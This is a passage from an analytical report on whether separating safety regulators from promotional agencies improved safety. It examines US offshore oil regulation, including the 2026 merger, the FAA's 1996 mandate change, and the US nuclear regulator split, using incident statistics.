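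BSEE's later rules changed with the administration, even though its separation from leasing did not. In 2016, under President Obama, it tightened its rules on blowout preventers and on safety equipment for producing wells. In 2018 and 2019, under President Trump, it relaxed parts of both, although the National Academies judge that the important well-control reforms survived.

### The record from 2009 to 2025

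Incident counts up to 2021 come from the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023), and later ones from BSEE's *Offshore Incident Statistics*. Counts up to 2017 cover the federal fiscal year, which ends on 30 September, so the first three rows fall before the split. The table leaves out the last three months of 2017, when the counts switched to calendar years. The last two columns use BSEE's calendar-year data, with recent hours from BSEE's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026).

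| Year | Deaths | Injuries | Fires | Losses of well control | Spills of a barrel or more | Citations per 100 well inspections | Hours worked (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4 | 239 | 144 | 3 | 51 | – | – |
| 2010 | 12 | 220 | 130 | 2 | 28 | 8 | 94 |
| 2011 | 3 | 249 | 106 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 125 |
| 2012 | 4 | 282 | 141 | 4 | 33 | 12 | 122 |
| 2013 | 3 | 310 | 109 | 9 | 24 | 11 | 116 |
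| 2014 | 1 | 280 | 121 | 4 | 21 | 10 | 127 |
| 2015 | 1 | 290 | 92 | 3 | 25 | 9 | 107 |
| 2016 | 1 | 174 | 82 | 1 | 19 | 13 | 78 |
| 2017 | 1 | 154 | 71 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 68 |
| 2018 | 1 | 171 | 77 | 1 | 19 | 5 | 69 |
| 2019 | 6 | 222 | 84 | 2 | 14 | 6 | 71 |
| 2020 | 6 | 160 | 87 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 51 |
| 2021 | 2 | 164 | 117 | 4 | 14 | 3 | 60 |
| 2022 | 1 | 199 | 126 | 5 | 17 | 5 | 71 |
| 2023 | 0 | 203 | 149 | 5 | 12 | 6 | 72 |
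| 2024 | 1 | 223 | 160 | 0 | 13 | 5 | 70 |
| 2025 | 0 | 192 | 182 | 0 | 9 | – | 69 |

Deaths have been rare since 2010, except in 2019 and 2020. Four of the six deaths in 2019 happened in a helicopter crash and a lifeboat accident, and other agencies regulate helicopters and lifeboats.

BSEE's figures go back to 2007, which allows a slightly fairer comparison. Injuries averaged 283 a year in the five financial years before the split and 267 in the five after it. Fires fell from 129 a year to 109, and losses of well control rose from 4.0 to 4.2. Spills, which include drilling mud and chemicals as well as oil, fell from 46 a year to 24. But spills had already dropped from 73 in 2007 to 10 in 2011, while one body still handled both leasing and safety.

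### Fewer injuries and less work

Injuries fell by 45% between 2014 and 2017, but hours worked fell by 46%, so injuries per hour stayed about the same. Low oil prices in those years probably did more than BSEE to reduce injuries.

A second set of figures is more favourable to the reforms. Since 2010, operators have had to report hours worked and the more serious injuries, those that lead to time off, lighter duties or a change of job. The rate of these injuries fell from 0.43 per 200,000 hours (roughly a year's work for 100 people) in 2011 to 0.27 in 2015. It was still about 0.3 in 2023 and 2024, then fell to 0.22 in 2025.

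The two sets of figures differ partly because companies seem to have changed what they report. In 2011 companies listed 271 serious injuries on their annual forms, but their incident reports contained only 249 injuries of all kinds. By 2019 the forms listed 107 serious injuries and the incident reports 222 injuries of all kinds. Companies were probably leaving many injuries out of their incident reports in the earlier years, and better reporting since then would hide a real improvement. The fall in serious injuries is the best evidence that offshore work became safer after 2011, but the split may not be the cause, because the compulsory safety management systems arrived at about the same time as BSEE.

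Injury rates are also weak evidence about disasters. The National Academies warn that they do not predict major accidents, and investigators found that the companies on the Deepwater Horizon had good records on everyday injuries.

Between 2010 and 2024, the number of production platforms fell from 3,389 to 1,413. Most of those removed were in shallow water, where the wells were old and low-pressure. Removing them reduced injuries and small spills, a decline the National Academies attribute to economics rather than safety policy. Much of the remaining production comes from deep water, where a blowout can do far more damage. Total spills could therefore fall without any reduction in the risk of another blowout like Deepwater Horizon.

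These counts are a poor measure of severity. In 2017, the table shows the fewest injuries and fires and no losses of well control, but a single undetected leak on the seabed released about 16,000 barrels of oil, the largest spill since Deepwater Horizon. The lack of a larger spill since Deepwater Horizon proves little. According to the magazine Resources, the waters MMS regulated had also gone from 1970 until that disaster without a platform or pipeline spill of more than a million gallons (about 24,000 barrels).

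### Fires, gas releases and losses of well control

Reported fires have more than doubled since 2017. The 2023 total was the highest in records going back to 1996, according to Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, and the annual total has risen twice since. In 2019 BSEE told companies that soot, charring, melting or a smell could be evidence of a reportable fire, which probably explains part of the increase. BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Performance Trends for Industry Benchmarking* (2025) grades recent fires by severity. The highest grade, for large fires and those that could have got out of control, went to about 9% of fires in 2022 (roughly eleven) and 2% in 2024 (roughly three), even though the total number of fires rose. The published grades start in 2022, so they don't show how many serious fires there were before the split.

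Gas releases rose even faster, from 9 in 2017 to 20 in 2019 and 121 in 2025. The 2019 notice also clarified which other incidents companies should report, so these counts are not comparable over time either.

Losses of well control are harder to explain by reporting. They peaked at nine in 2013, fell to none in 2017, and rose to five in both 2022 and 2023. There was much less drilling by then, so the rate rose more than the count. BSEE reported 0.13 losses per million hours of drilling and other well work in 2013, and between 0.21 and 0.23 in each year from 2021 to 2023. BSEE (2024) acknowledged that the rate had stayed high and said investigations would determine whether well control needed more of its attention. There were no losses in 2024 or 2025.

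Numbers this small vary a lot by chance. If the true average had always been three a year, about one year in twenty would have no losses and almost one in five would have five or more. The loss rate was about 0.09 per million hours in 2010 and 2011 and 0.08 from 2012 to 2025. The first figure is based on only seven events, so a moderate improvement or deterioration could easily have gone unnoticed.

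Citations per well inspection fell by about two-thirds between 2011 and 2024, and much of the fall came in a single year. From 2016 to 2017, citations for well operations dropped from 282 to 111 and those for production from 2,179 to 1,481, even though inspectors carried out more inspections. President Trump, who favoured lighter regulation, took office in January 2017. The National Academies caution that citations can vary with policies and administrations, so the drop may reflect more lenient inspectors rather than better compliance.

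### Two assessments of the split

*An analysis of the trends in US offshore oil and gas safety* (Gernand, 2019), a conference paper from Penn State University, compared the industry's record on fires, explosions, spills, gas releases, collisions, injuries and deaths before and after BSEE was created. Without detailed employment records for each facility, Gernand estimated the industry's exposure to risk from the number of rigs and the amount of oil and gas produced.

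In linear regressions, the industry appeared to have become safer in recent years, but the difference between the years before and after 2011 was not yet statistically significant. Gernand expected it to become significant if later years were as good as 2016 and 2017, but most measures have since been worse. Between 2016–2017 and 2018–2025, average annual injuries rose from 164 to 192 and average annual fires from 77 to 123. Only spills and collisions stayed below their earlier averages.

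Whether safety appears to have improved also depends on the measure of exposure. Between 2014 and 2017, injuries fell by about half per barrel of oil produced but rose by a tenth per active rig. The two rates diverged because oil production rose by 17% while the number of active rigs halved.

Gernand also used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and found that higher risk was associated with an incident's water depth, distance from shore, time of day and quarter of the year. Gernand concluded that BSEE's enforcement did not appear to be a direct cause of the improvement, which is evidence against the idea that the new bureau made the industry safer through tougher enforcement. It is weaker evidence on whether a separate agency wrote better rules or gave safety more weight inside the department.

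The National Academies called the trends in fires, losses of well control and similar incidents "inconclusive". They thought the reforms since 2010 should be reducing the risk of a major accident, but they lacked the data to confirm it. They also wrote that nobody had presented compelling evidence that either BSEE or MMS had "acted inappropriately in its oversight of the offshore industry".

That remark is hard to reconcile with the gifts that some MMS inspectors had accepted from companies. It is easier to defend if it refers only to the conflict between leasing and safety, since the Deepwater Horizon commission had not identified a safeguard that officials dropped to protect revenue. This does not show that the oversight was good. The National Academies themselves found that BSEE had been slow to concentrate its inspections on the most dangerous activities and still paid too much attention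 to equipment and too little to how companies managed safety. Earlier reports had made similar criticisms of MMS.

Walter Cruickshank, who worked for US offshore regulators for more than forty years, thought that creating BSEE automatically put a safety official in the regular meetings between the department's political leaders and its agency heads (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*). Before that, offshore safety had mostly come up after an accident. His account supports the argument that separation moves disputes up to people with more authority. Cruickshank thought a combined agency could give safety the same prominence, but only if its managers wanted to.

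### The merger

The Interior Department announced on 3 April 2026 that it would merge BOEM and BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration. Ryan Zinke, President Trump's first interior secretary, had considered the idea in 2017. Two days before the announcement, BSEE (2026) praised record oil production under the administration's "Energy Dominance agenda" for strengthening energy security and supporting jobs. The 2011 split had taken leasing away from the safety regulator, but both agencies remained part of an administration that wanted more oil.

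The department justified the merger mainly on grounds of efficiency. It said the merger would improve coordination between leasing, permitting, inspection and environmental oversight while keeping all existing protections, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Streamline Offshore Management in Regulator Overhaul* (2026). The government also wanted to start seabed mining, and a lobbyist for one mining company told Northey and Stevenson that a combined agency could reduce duplicated work and speed up decisions. James Noe, an offshore energy lobbyist, said that oil companies had not found the 2011 split especially objectionable and had not pushed to reverse it.

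Critics replied that leasing would again crowd out safety. The Deepwater Horizon commission's lead investigator called the plan "exceedingly reckless". Juliette Kayyem, who coordinated the national response to the 2010 spill, argued that safety regulation is supposed to slow companies down, so efficiency is the wrong test. In *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, the environmental group NRDC warned of a return to the ethics problems and regulatory capture of MMS.

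The two bureaus were also losing staff during this debate. They employed about 1,500 people under President Biden and about 1,000 by April 2026, and the administration proposed a further cut to 874. It also proposed cutting their funding by 42% in a year, while a 2025 law required more oil and gas lease sales. BSEE's top official in Alaska wrote that cuts had left the office there "below sustainable levels", and the administration put the official on leave after the comment made news.

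Merging two bodies can free staff for inspections by removing duplicated office work. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, told a congressional hearing in May that he was moving communications, IT and human resources staff into his own office and wanted "more inspectors". Later counts can be compared with the 2024 average of 126 inspectors to see whether the number rose.

On 8 July, four Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight. GAO was still deciding whether to take up the request, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026). Burgum signed the order creating the new agency on 10 July (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026).

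Within a week, the agency issued a proposed notice for its first sale of seabed mineral leases (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale*). It had completed the sale by November (The Maritime Executive, 2026, *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre*). The department already handled leasing before the merger, so the speed of this sale does not show that safety had lost priority.

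### How to test the merger

Researchers rarely get to see a government undo a split. If inspections became stricter after 2011 and more lenient after 2026, the change of structure would be a more plausible cause than if there had been only one reform. But any difference in safety outcomes will take years to detect. Even 15 losses of well control in the three years to mid-2029 would not be clear evidence that the merger had reduced safety, because there were 14 from 2021 to 2023, when BSEE was a separate bureau. This is true even though, at an average of three a year, chance alone would produce 15 or more in three years only about 4% of the time.

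Decisions that cost companies money would provide an earlier test. Inspectors can issue a warning, or shut down a piece of equipment or a whole facility. If promotion and safety interfere with each other, shutdowns per visit should fall after the merger, especially when oil prices are high or a lease sale is close. Researchers could also check how often the agency grants exceptions to its drilling rules, and whether its top safety official still attends the secretary's regular meetings. The best outcome measures would be losses of well control per hour of drilling, severe fires and serious injuries per hour worked, and spills of more than 50 barrels. Seabed mining would need separate figures, because it is a new industry with different hazards.

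Several other changes already confound a simple before-and-after comparison. The staff cuts and the extra lease sales could each weaken oversight under either structure. NRDC also accuses the administration of weakening the well control rule, and a weaker rule could increase blowouts even if inspectors were as strict as before. The records are changing too. The new agency has removed incident, inspection and platform numbers from its annual performance table, though it still publishes them elsewhere, and it has corrected errors in the figures for hours and injuries from 2020 to 2024. Bud's Offshore Energy had already complained that BSEE took 14 months to publish its 2022 incident data.

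Many of the staff cuts came while BSEE was still separate, which helps somewhat in distinguishing their effect from the merger's. Bud's Offshore Energy reports that inspections stayed roughly constant in 2025 while citations fell. If shutdowns per visit were stable until July 2026 and then dropped without further cuts to inspection staff, the merger would be the more likely cause. If they began falling in 2025, as staff left, the loss of staff would explain at least part of the decline.

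## Aviation: the 1996 removal of promotion from the FAA's mandate

In October 1996 the US Congress made safety the top priority of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and struck some promotional wording from its statute. The agency kept its staff and functions, so any effect had to come from the new wording. Fatal accidents on US airlines have become much rarer since then, but they were already becoming rarer at about the same pace before 1996.

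### ValuJet and the call for a single mission

Congress created the FAA in 1958, after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956 and killed 128 people. It put the agency in charge of air traffic control and safety rules, and told it to encourage the development of civil aviation. The FAA sold no leases and set no fares, so it had less to gain from growth than the US offshore regulator, though it later gave large grants for expanding airports.

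On 11 May 1996 a jet belonging to ValuJet, a fast-growing low-fare airline, caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The fire probably began with oxygen generators in the cargo hold. The transportation secretary, Federico Peña, and the FAA's head, David Hinson, insisted that the airline was safe. A month of intensive inspections then revealed serious faults in its maintenance, and ValuJet stopped flying on 17 June. It got its operating certificate back at the end of August, according to the FAA's *A Historical Perspective*.

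On 18 June Peña asked Congress to make safety the FAA's one primary mission. At a hearing a week later, Bud Shuster, who chaired the House transportation committee, called the idea a "red herring" (U.S. House of Representatives' *Aviation Safety* (1996)). His reason was that the law already put safety first. He wanted to take the FAA out of the Department of Transportation instead, which the House had already voted to do.

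The hearing exposed failures that changing the wording of the FAA's mandate might not fix. James Oberstar, the committee's senior Democrat, described an FAA staff memo of 14 February, which never reached Hinson, that suggested making ValuJet requalify as an airline immediately. At least 13 of the 34 incidents that the FAA cited when it grounded ValuJet had happened before the crash. Shuster relayed allegations that the newest airlines got the least experienced inspectors, and that inspectors were afraid to tell managers about problems. A badly run inspectorate could have all these failures even if it had no interest in the industry's growth. Some of the pressure for growth also came from Congress. The subcommittee's chairman, John Duncan, warned at the same hearing that over-regulation could leave the country with only one or two large airlines.

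The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, found a clearer case of the FAA weighing safety against cost. In its 1997 report, the NTSB partly blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in cargo holds like ValuJet's. The NTSB had asked for them after a cargo fire in 1988, but the FAA had decided that the benefits did not justify the cost. An agency without a promotional duty might have decided the same, since US regulators generally have to compare the costs and benefits of major rules.

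### What Congress struck out and what it left

Section 401 of the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* is titled "Elimination of dual mandate", but it removed only part of the FAA's duty to promote aviation. The section made safety and security "the highest priorities in air commerce". It deleted the words "its development and" from a clause on regulating air commerce to promote its development and safety. In another clause, Congress changed "promoting, encouraging" to "encouraging" and added a reference to new aviation technology. The FAA still had a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics, under a section headed "Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce".

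The House had wanted to strike the promotional language from that section too, but the final bill followed the Senate version and kept it. House and Senate negotiators wrote that they did not intend to change the FAA's "current organization or functions" but wanted to address "any public perceptions" that promoting air commerce could conflict with regulating its safety. Senator Olympia Snowe, who had sponsored a bill to carry out Peña's request, told the Senate that the act would end the agency's "dual and dueling missions" and make safety its only one (Congressional Record (1996)). The text of the act is closer to the negotiators' account than to Snowe's.

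The same act authorised $2.28 billion for airport improvements in the following year, so the FAA's incentive to promote aviation probably changed little. If the new wording had any effect, it was probably to clarify which goal came first.

### Fatal accidents before and after the change

The table uses figures for large airlines from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* and for commuter airlines from its *Table 2-10. U.S. Commuter Air Carrier Safety Data*. The last row comes from an NTSB study that the Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) summarises.

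| Years | Fatal accidents, large airlines | Per million flight hours | Fatal accidents, large and commuter airlines | Per billion miles flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 7 | 0.80 | 14 | 3.6 |
| 1990–92 | 14 | 0.39 | 33 | 2.0 |
| 1993–96 | 13 | 0.24 | 23 | 0.9 |
| 1997–2000 | 10 | 0.15 | 17 (to 1999) | 0.8 (to 1999) |
| 2001–17 | 23 | 0.06 | – | – |

The trend in large airlines' fatal accidents per flight hour did not change in 1996. The rate fell by about 12% a year between the first two multi-year periods in the table, by about 12% a year between the next two, and by about 8% a year after that. Comparing only 1990–96 with 1997–2000, when the rate was half as high, makes the act look very effective because it leaves out the longer trend.

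The right-hand columns count large and commuter airlines together because in March 1997 the FAA moved most commuter planes with ten or more seats into the large-airline category. Combining them avoids a break in the series, although it may count one 1991 collision twice. The combined rate more than halved around 1993 and barely changed after the act. The commuter flights that remained outside the large-airline category had five fatal accidents in 1999.

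These numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect. If the existing trend predicted ten fatal accidents in four years, chance alone could easily produce anything from four to seventeen. The new wording could have prevented a third of fatal accidents, and the drop would still be indistinguishable from chance.

Counting all accidents instead of only fatal ones gives a different result. The rate for large airlines rose from 0.33 per 100,000 departures in 1990–96 to 0.47 in 1997–2000, partly because of the added commuter flights. Darby's *Air Taxis Show Best Safety Gain Among U.S. Operators* (2006) reports that it had fallen to 0.27 by 2004. Passengers would not call many of these accidents crashes, and the 1996 act ordered the NTSB to classify accidents more clearly. AVweb's *NTSB* reports that 12.5% of large-airline accidents were fatal in 1983–2000 but only 4.1% were in 2001–17, while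 the number of accidents hardly changed.

By 2009, when a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo killed 50 people, the fatal accident rate on scheduled flights was 0.01 per 100,000 departures (AeroSafety World, 2010). Scheduled airlines had no deaths in 2010 or 2011 (Darby, *Absolute Zero*, 2012), and the major airlines had no onboard deaths in 2024 (National Safety Council, *Airplane Crashes*). In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

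### Other reasons for the improvement

The FAA had finished several safety reforms, or had them well under way, before Congress removed promotion from its mandate. In February 1995, after a series of crashes, the FAA published a plan with 173 safety initiatives and agreed with airlines and pilots to use flight-recorder data to spot dangerous trends. In December 1995 it announced that commuter planes with 10 to 30 seats would have to meet the stricter rules for major airlines. By the end of 1996 it had put 22 airport radars into service to detect wind shear, the sudden changes in wind that had contributed to a fatal crash in Charlotte in 1994.

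The 1996 act also contained measures more likely to prevent accidents than section 401. It stopped the FAA from disclosing safety information that airlines volunteered, if disclosure would discourage them from sharing it. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives had argued that fear of publicity was holding back programmes for sharing such information. Another section required a computer system to direct inspectors towards the greatest risks, with full deployment by the end of 1999. Airlines also had to check a pilot's record with previous employers before hiring. Congress authorised 11% more for the FAA's operations in 1997 than it had provided in 1996, and gave the agency more control over its rules, staff and purchasing.

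In 1998 the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studied past accidents and chose the measures likely to prevent the most deaths. It aimed to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and later reported a fall of 83%. Some of that fall may have had other causes, but the team promoted specific remedies, such as equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, which the FAA made compulsory on airliners by 2005.

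Aircraft also improved. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* puts the fatal accident rate of the newest generation of airliners at 0.04 per million flights, about a third of the previous generation's. The newest aircraft are also younger on average, so design may not explain the whole gap, and Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells them.

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights worldwide in 2025, or 0.21 per million. Large US airlines had 0.48 per million departures in 1990–96. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ somewhat, but flying worldwide, where most airlines answer to other regulators, is now safer than flying in the United States was before the act. Much of the US improvement would probably have happened under the FAA's old mandate.

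### Inspectors and airlines

Audits don't provide a consistent count of inspections or fines before and after 1996, but they show that some old problems lasted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 1998 that about 96% of FAA inspections between 1990 and 1996 recorded no problem or violation. Some inspectors told GAO that they did not report everything they saw, partly because of the paperwork. In 2005 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that inspectors had missed about a quarter of the planned inspections at the large airlines it examined, even though the FAA had its risk-based system by then.

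The clearest evidence of the FAA's closeness to an airline comes from Southwest. In March 2007, more than a decade after Congress made safety the agency's highest priority, Southwest told the FAA that it had missed compulsory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the report and let the planes keep flying. They made another 1,451 flights before the airline finished the checks, which found cracks in six of the planes. In 2008 the inspector general described the local FAA office's relationship with Southwest as "overly collaborative".

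Southwest had used a programme that spares airlines a fine if they report their own violations and fix them promptly. Such programmes also supply much of the data that helps prevent accidents, so some closeness between regulator and industry is useful. In 2015 the FAA went further and told inspectors to favour cooperation over penalties when a company was willing to correct its mistakes. GAO found in 2020 that the FAA had not evaluated whether this policy improved safety.

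### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Neither accident appears in the US airline figures, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. A regulator's domestic record can therefore look excellent even when it has made a disastrous mistake in approving an aircraft flown worldwide.

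The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. The inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that FAA engineers did not know enough about the software to assess it properly. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development and had not clearly explained the change to them. The panel also found signs that Boeing put undue pressure on employees doing the FAA's work.

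The House transportation committee's 2020 report is the best evidence on whether FAA managers favoured industry. It described FAA managers siding with Boeing against their own specialists, who wanted better protection for the 737 MAX's rudder cables. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA reported experiencing potential undue pressure.

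An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary was more favourable, concluding in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation should continue. Delegation began long before 1996, and the FAA could not do all the work itself without hiring many more engineers. Congress had also told the FAA to make fuller use of delegation, in a law enacted 24 days before the first crash.

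The MAX reviews strongly suggest that the new wording did not end the FAA's closeness to industry, but they are weaker evidence against separation in general. The FAA still had a duty to encourage aviation and still depended on Boeing's expertise. A regulator in a different department might have depended on that expertise just as much.

Congress tightened control over delegated work in December 2020, partly by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who do it. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that the agency's oversight of Boeing had been "too hands-off", with too many paperwork audits and too few inspections.

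### Commercial spaceflight, where the duty to promote remained

The FAA has regulated private rocket launches since 1995, when it took over an office from elsewhere in the Department of Transportation. The law on launches still requires the department to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" them. The FAA therefore regulates spaceflight under an explicit duty to promote it, despite the softened mandate for aviation.

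The FAA can refuse a launch licence to protect people on the ground or in aircraft, but it has much less power to protect people on board a spacecraft. Since 2004 Congress has barred it from writing most safety rules for passengers and crew, except in response to a death, a serious injury or an event that came close to causing either. Companies must instead warn passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Congress has extended the ban several times, most recently in 2024, when it extended it to 1 January 2028. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Transportation to make launch licensing faster and less burdensome.

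GAO counted about 50 mishaps in roughly 430 licensed launches between 2000 and January 2023. None killed or seriously injured a member of the public. Rockets fail far more often than airliners regardless of who regulates them, so comparing their accident rates would reveal little about the mandate's effect on safety.

A fatal test flight in October 2014 is more informative. SpaceShipTwo, a craft for carrying tourists to the edge of space, broke up over California after the co-pilot, who was killed, unlocked its movable tail too early. The FAA had waived a requirement for the builder to analyse the hazards of human error, although the builder had not asked it to. The NTSB found that pressure from FAA managers to approve permits within the 120-day legal limit had interfered with staff's ability to evaluate them. This looks like the interference between promotion and safety that the two-task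 model describes, but a safety-only agency with the same deadline might have done the same.

In 2006 GAO looked for a conflict between the two roles and found no evidence of one, though it warned that the risk would grow with space tourism. The FAA has also penalised launch companies. In September 2024 it proposed fining SpaceX about $633,000 for breaking the terms of its licences.

Space passengers have less protection mainly because Congress barred the FAA from providing it. The same politicians wrote both this ban and the FAA's duty to promote the young space industry, probably in both cases to help it grow. Removing the duty but keeping the ban would leave the FAA just as unable to act.

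### Separating air traffic control from its regulator

The FAA also runs air traffic control and regulates the safety of its own controllers. Many countries have given these jobs to different bodies. Canada, for instance, sold its air traffic system to a non-profit company in 1996 and left the government to regulate it. Such a split means the regulator no longer has to police part of its own organisation, but it need not affect promotion, because the regulator could still have a duty to help airlines grow.

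In 2005 GAO examined Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany and New Zealand, which had all moved air traffic control into separate commercial bodies. The available data suggested that safety had stayed the same or improved, but a lack of good figures from before the reforms limited the comparison. The reforms also changed how the systems were funded and managed, so any gains may not have come from independent regulation.

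A separate regulator does not guarantee safe air traffic control. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. A Swiss company was controlling both aircraft, and a separate government agency regulated that company. Investigators found that the company had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while a second rested.

The January 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport shows what can go wrong when the same agency regulates air traffic and manages it. The NTSB found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter came within about a nautical mile of each other near the airport, with less than 400 feet between them vertically. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA already had data on these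 encounters, but it had also designed the helicopter route and employed the controllers who managed the traffic. An outside regulator with the same data could have ordered a change without having to find fault with its own agency.

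## Nuclear power: the 1975 split in the United States and the 2012 split in Japan

The United States took responsibility for regulating reactor safety away from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in January 1975, and Japan took it away from its economy ministry in September 2012. Dangerous incidents at American reactors later became much rarer, but the improvement followed the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 rather than the split. Japan's new regulator has been stricter than the old one, but most of the country's reactors have been idle for most of the time since the split, so the accident record provides very little evidence about whether the split improved safety.

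### What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited

By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to divide the AEC, according to the NRC's *History*. Critics thought it too lenient. Some supporters hoped a split would speed up licensing, and after the 1973 Arab oil embargo President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing. The split was therefore partly an attempt to help the industry grow.

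Safety regulation had been a small part of the Atomic Energy Commission's work. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, writes that the agency spent most of its attention and money on nuclear weapons and on promoting nuclear power. Congress gave the weapons and promotion work to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and gave licensing and rule-making to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

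The regulatory staff moved to the NRC with their rulebook, and existing reactor licences stayed in force. Four of the first five commissioners had AEC experience (Geiger 2026, *The transformation of the NRC*). The main change was that commissioners who were also responsible for developing nuclear power could no longer overrule the safety staff, as they could at the AEC. Safety decisions became "less susceptible to being overridden by developmental priorities" (NRC, *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*).

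The AEC had already begun to change. In October 1971 its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told an industry audience not to expect the agency "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". From early 1972 it held 135 days of hearings on emergency cooling systems, which flood a reactor that is losing its normal coolant, and then made small but important changes to the rules. In September 1974 it ordered about twenty reactors to shut so that their owners could look for cracked pipes. The NRC gave a similar order in January 1975, within days of opening. By 1974 the AEC was evidently willing to impose costs on the industry, so less of the NRC's later strictness can be attributed to the split.

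In 1977, two years after the split, Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a strong supporter of nuclear power that had been the AEC's only oversight committee. Its abolition could also have made regulators bolder.

### Why meltdowns cannot settle the question

Some of the fuel in the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan melted in 1966, when the AEC regulated nuclear power. In 1979, four years after the NRC replaced it as regulator, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island melted. One accident under each agency is far too few to compare their safety records, and a long period without accidents would be weaker evidence than one might expect.

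Suppose that before a reform, core damage (overheating that ruins a reactor's fuel) happened once in every 3,000 reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. If the reform changed nothing, the chance of getting through n reactor-years without core damage would be:

e^(−n/3,000)

The old rate can be rejected with 95% confidence only when the chance of having no accidents at that rate falls to 5%. This takes 3,000 × ln 20, or about 9,000, reactor-years without an accident, which would take a country with 100 reactors 90 years. Even if the reform had halved the risk, the chance of going that long without an accident would be only 22%.

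American power reactors have run for roughly 4,600 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. Even if the rate had been one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, there would have been about a 22% chance of seeing none over that period, so any useful evidence about the split has to come from precursor events.

### Near misses before and after Three Mile Island

In 1979 the NRC began to score precursors, which are events that could have led to core damage. Plant owners must report failures of safety equipment, and analysts estimate the chance that each event would lead to core damage, given everything that had already gone wrong. For example, a reactor might lose its normal cooling water while one of its two backup pumps is out for repair. If the other pump fails one time in 100, and operators fail to fix the problem in time one time in ten, the chance of core damage is 1/100 × 1/10, or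 one in 1,000. The NRC calls an event with at least that chance a significant precursor.

The counts below come from the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The reactor-years are approximate totals of the reactors licensed to operate in each year.

| Years | Significant precursors | Reactor-years | Precursors per 100 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | 22 | 270 | 8 |
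| 1980–81 | 6 | 150 | 4 |
| 1982–86 | 6 | 440 | 1.4 |
| 1987–2002 | 4 | 1,720 | 0.2 |
| 2003–23 | 0 | 2,100 | 0 |

The list omits the Three Mile Island accident because the reactor's core actually melted. It does include an earlier event at the same reactor in April 1978, when steam relief valves stuck open after a shutdown.

The NRC's first years show no sign of improvement. There was one significant precursor in 1976, then eight in 1977 and seven in 1978. Five of the six in 1979 came after Three Mile Island, so the decline in precursors seems to have begun around 1980.

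Part of the decline may come from changes in method. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, warns against reading a long-run trend into these reports, because analysts kept changing how they chose events and modelled plants. The early models were crude and used the same assumptions for very different plants. Later models included more of the plants' backup equipment, which lowers the scores.

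The fairest comparison is between 1969–79 and 1980–81, because analysts used the same process for both periods. They estimated a core damage rate of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years for the first period and 0.16 for the second, about a fourteenth as high. Precursors of all sizes were about as common per reactor in both periods, but in the second, fewer combined several failures and some safety systems had become more reliable.

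That estimate depends heavily on a few events. In March 1978 a power failure disabled instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California. Operators misled by false readings let the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, boil dry. The NRC puts the chance of core damage at three in ten, about twice the combined chances of the other 21 events in the table's first row. The fall in the number of significant precursors, from 8 to 4 per 100 reactor-years, depends less on Rancho Seco, but chance alone could plausibly explain it. Including the later years strengthens the case for a real improvement, despite the changes in method.

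The 1969–79 estimate also combines six years of the AEC with five of the NRC, so it cannot show whether anything changed in 1975. Separate estimates for 1969–74 and 1975–78, made with the same method, would test the split more directly, but they would still be rough because the United States had fewer than 60 power reactors in 1974.

### What changed after the accident

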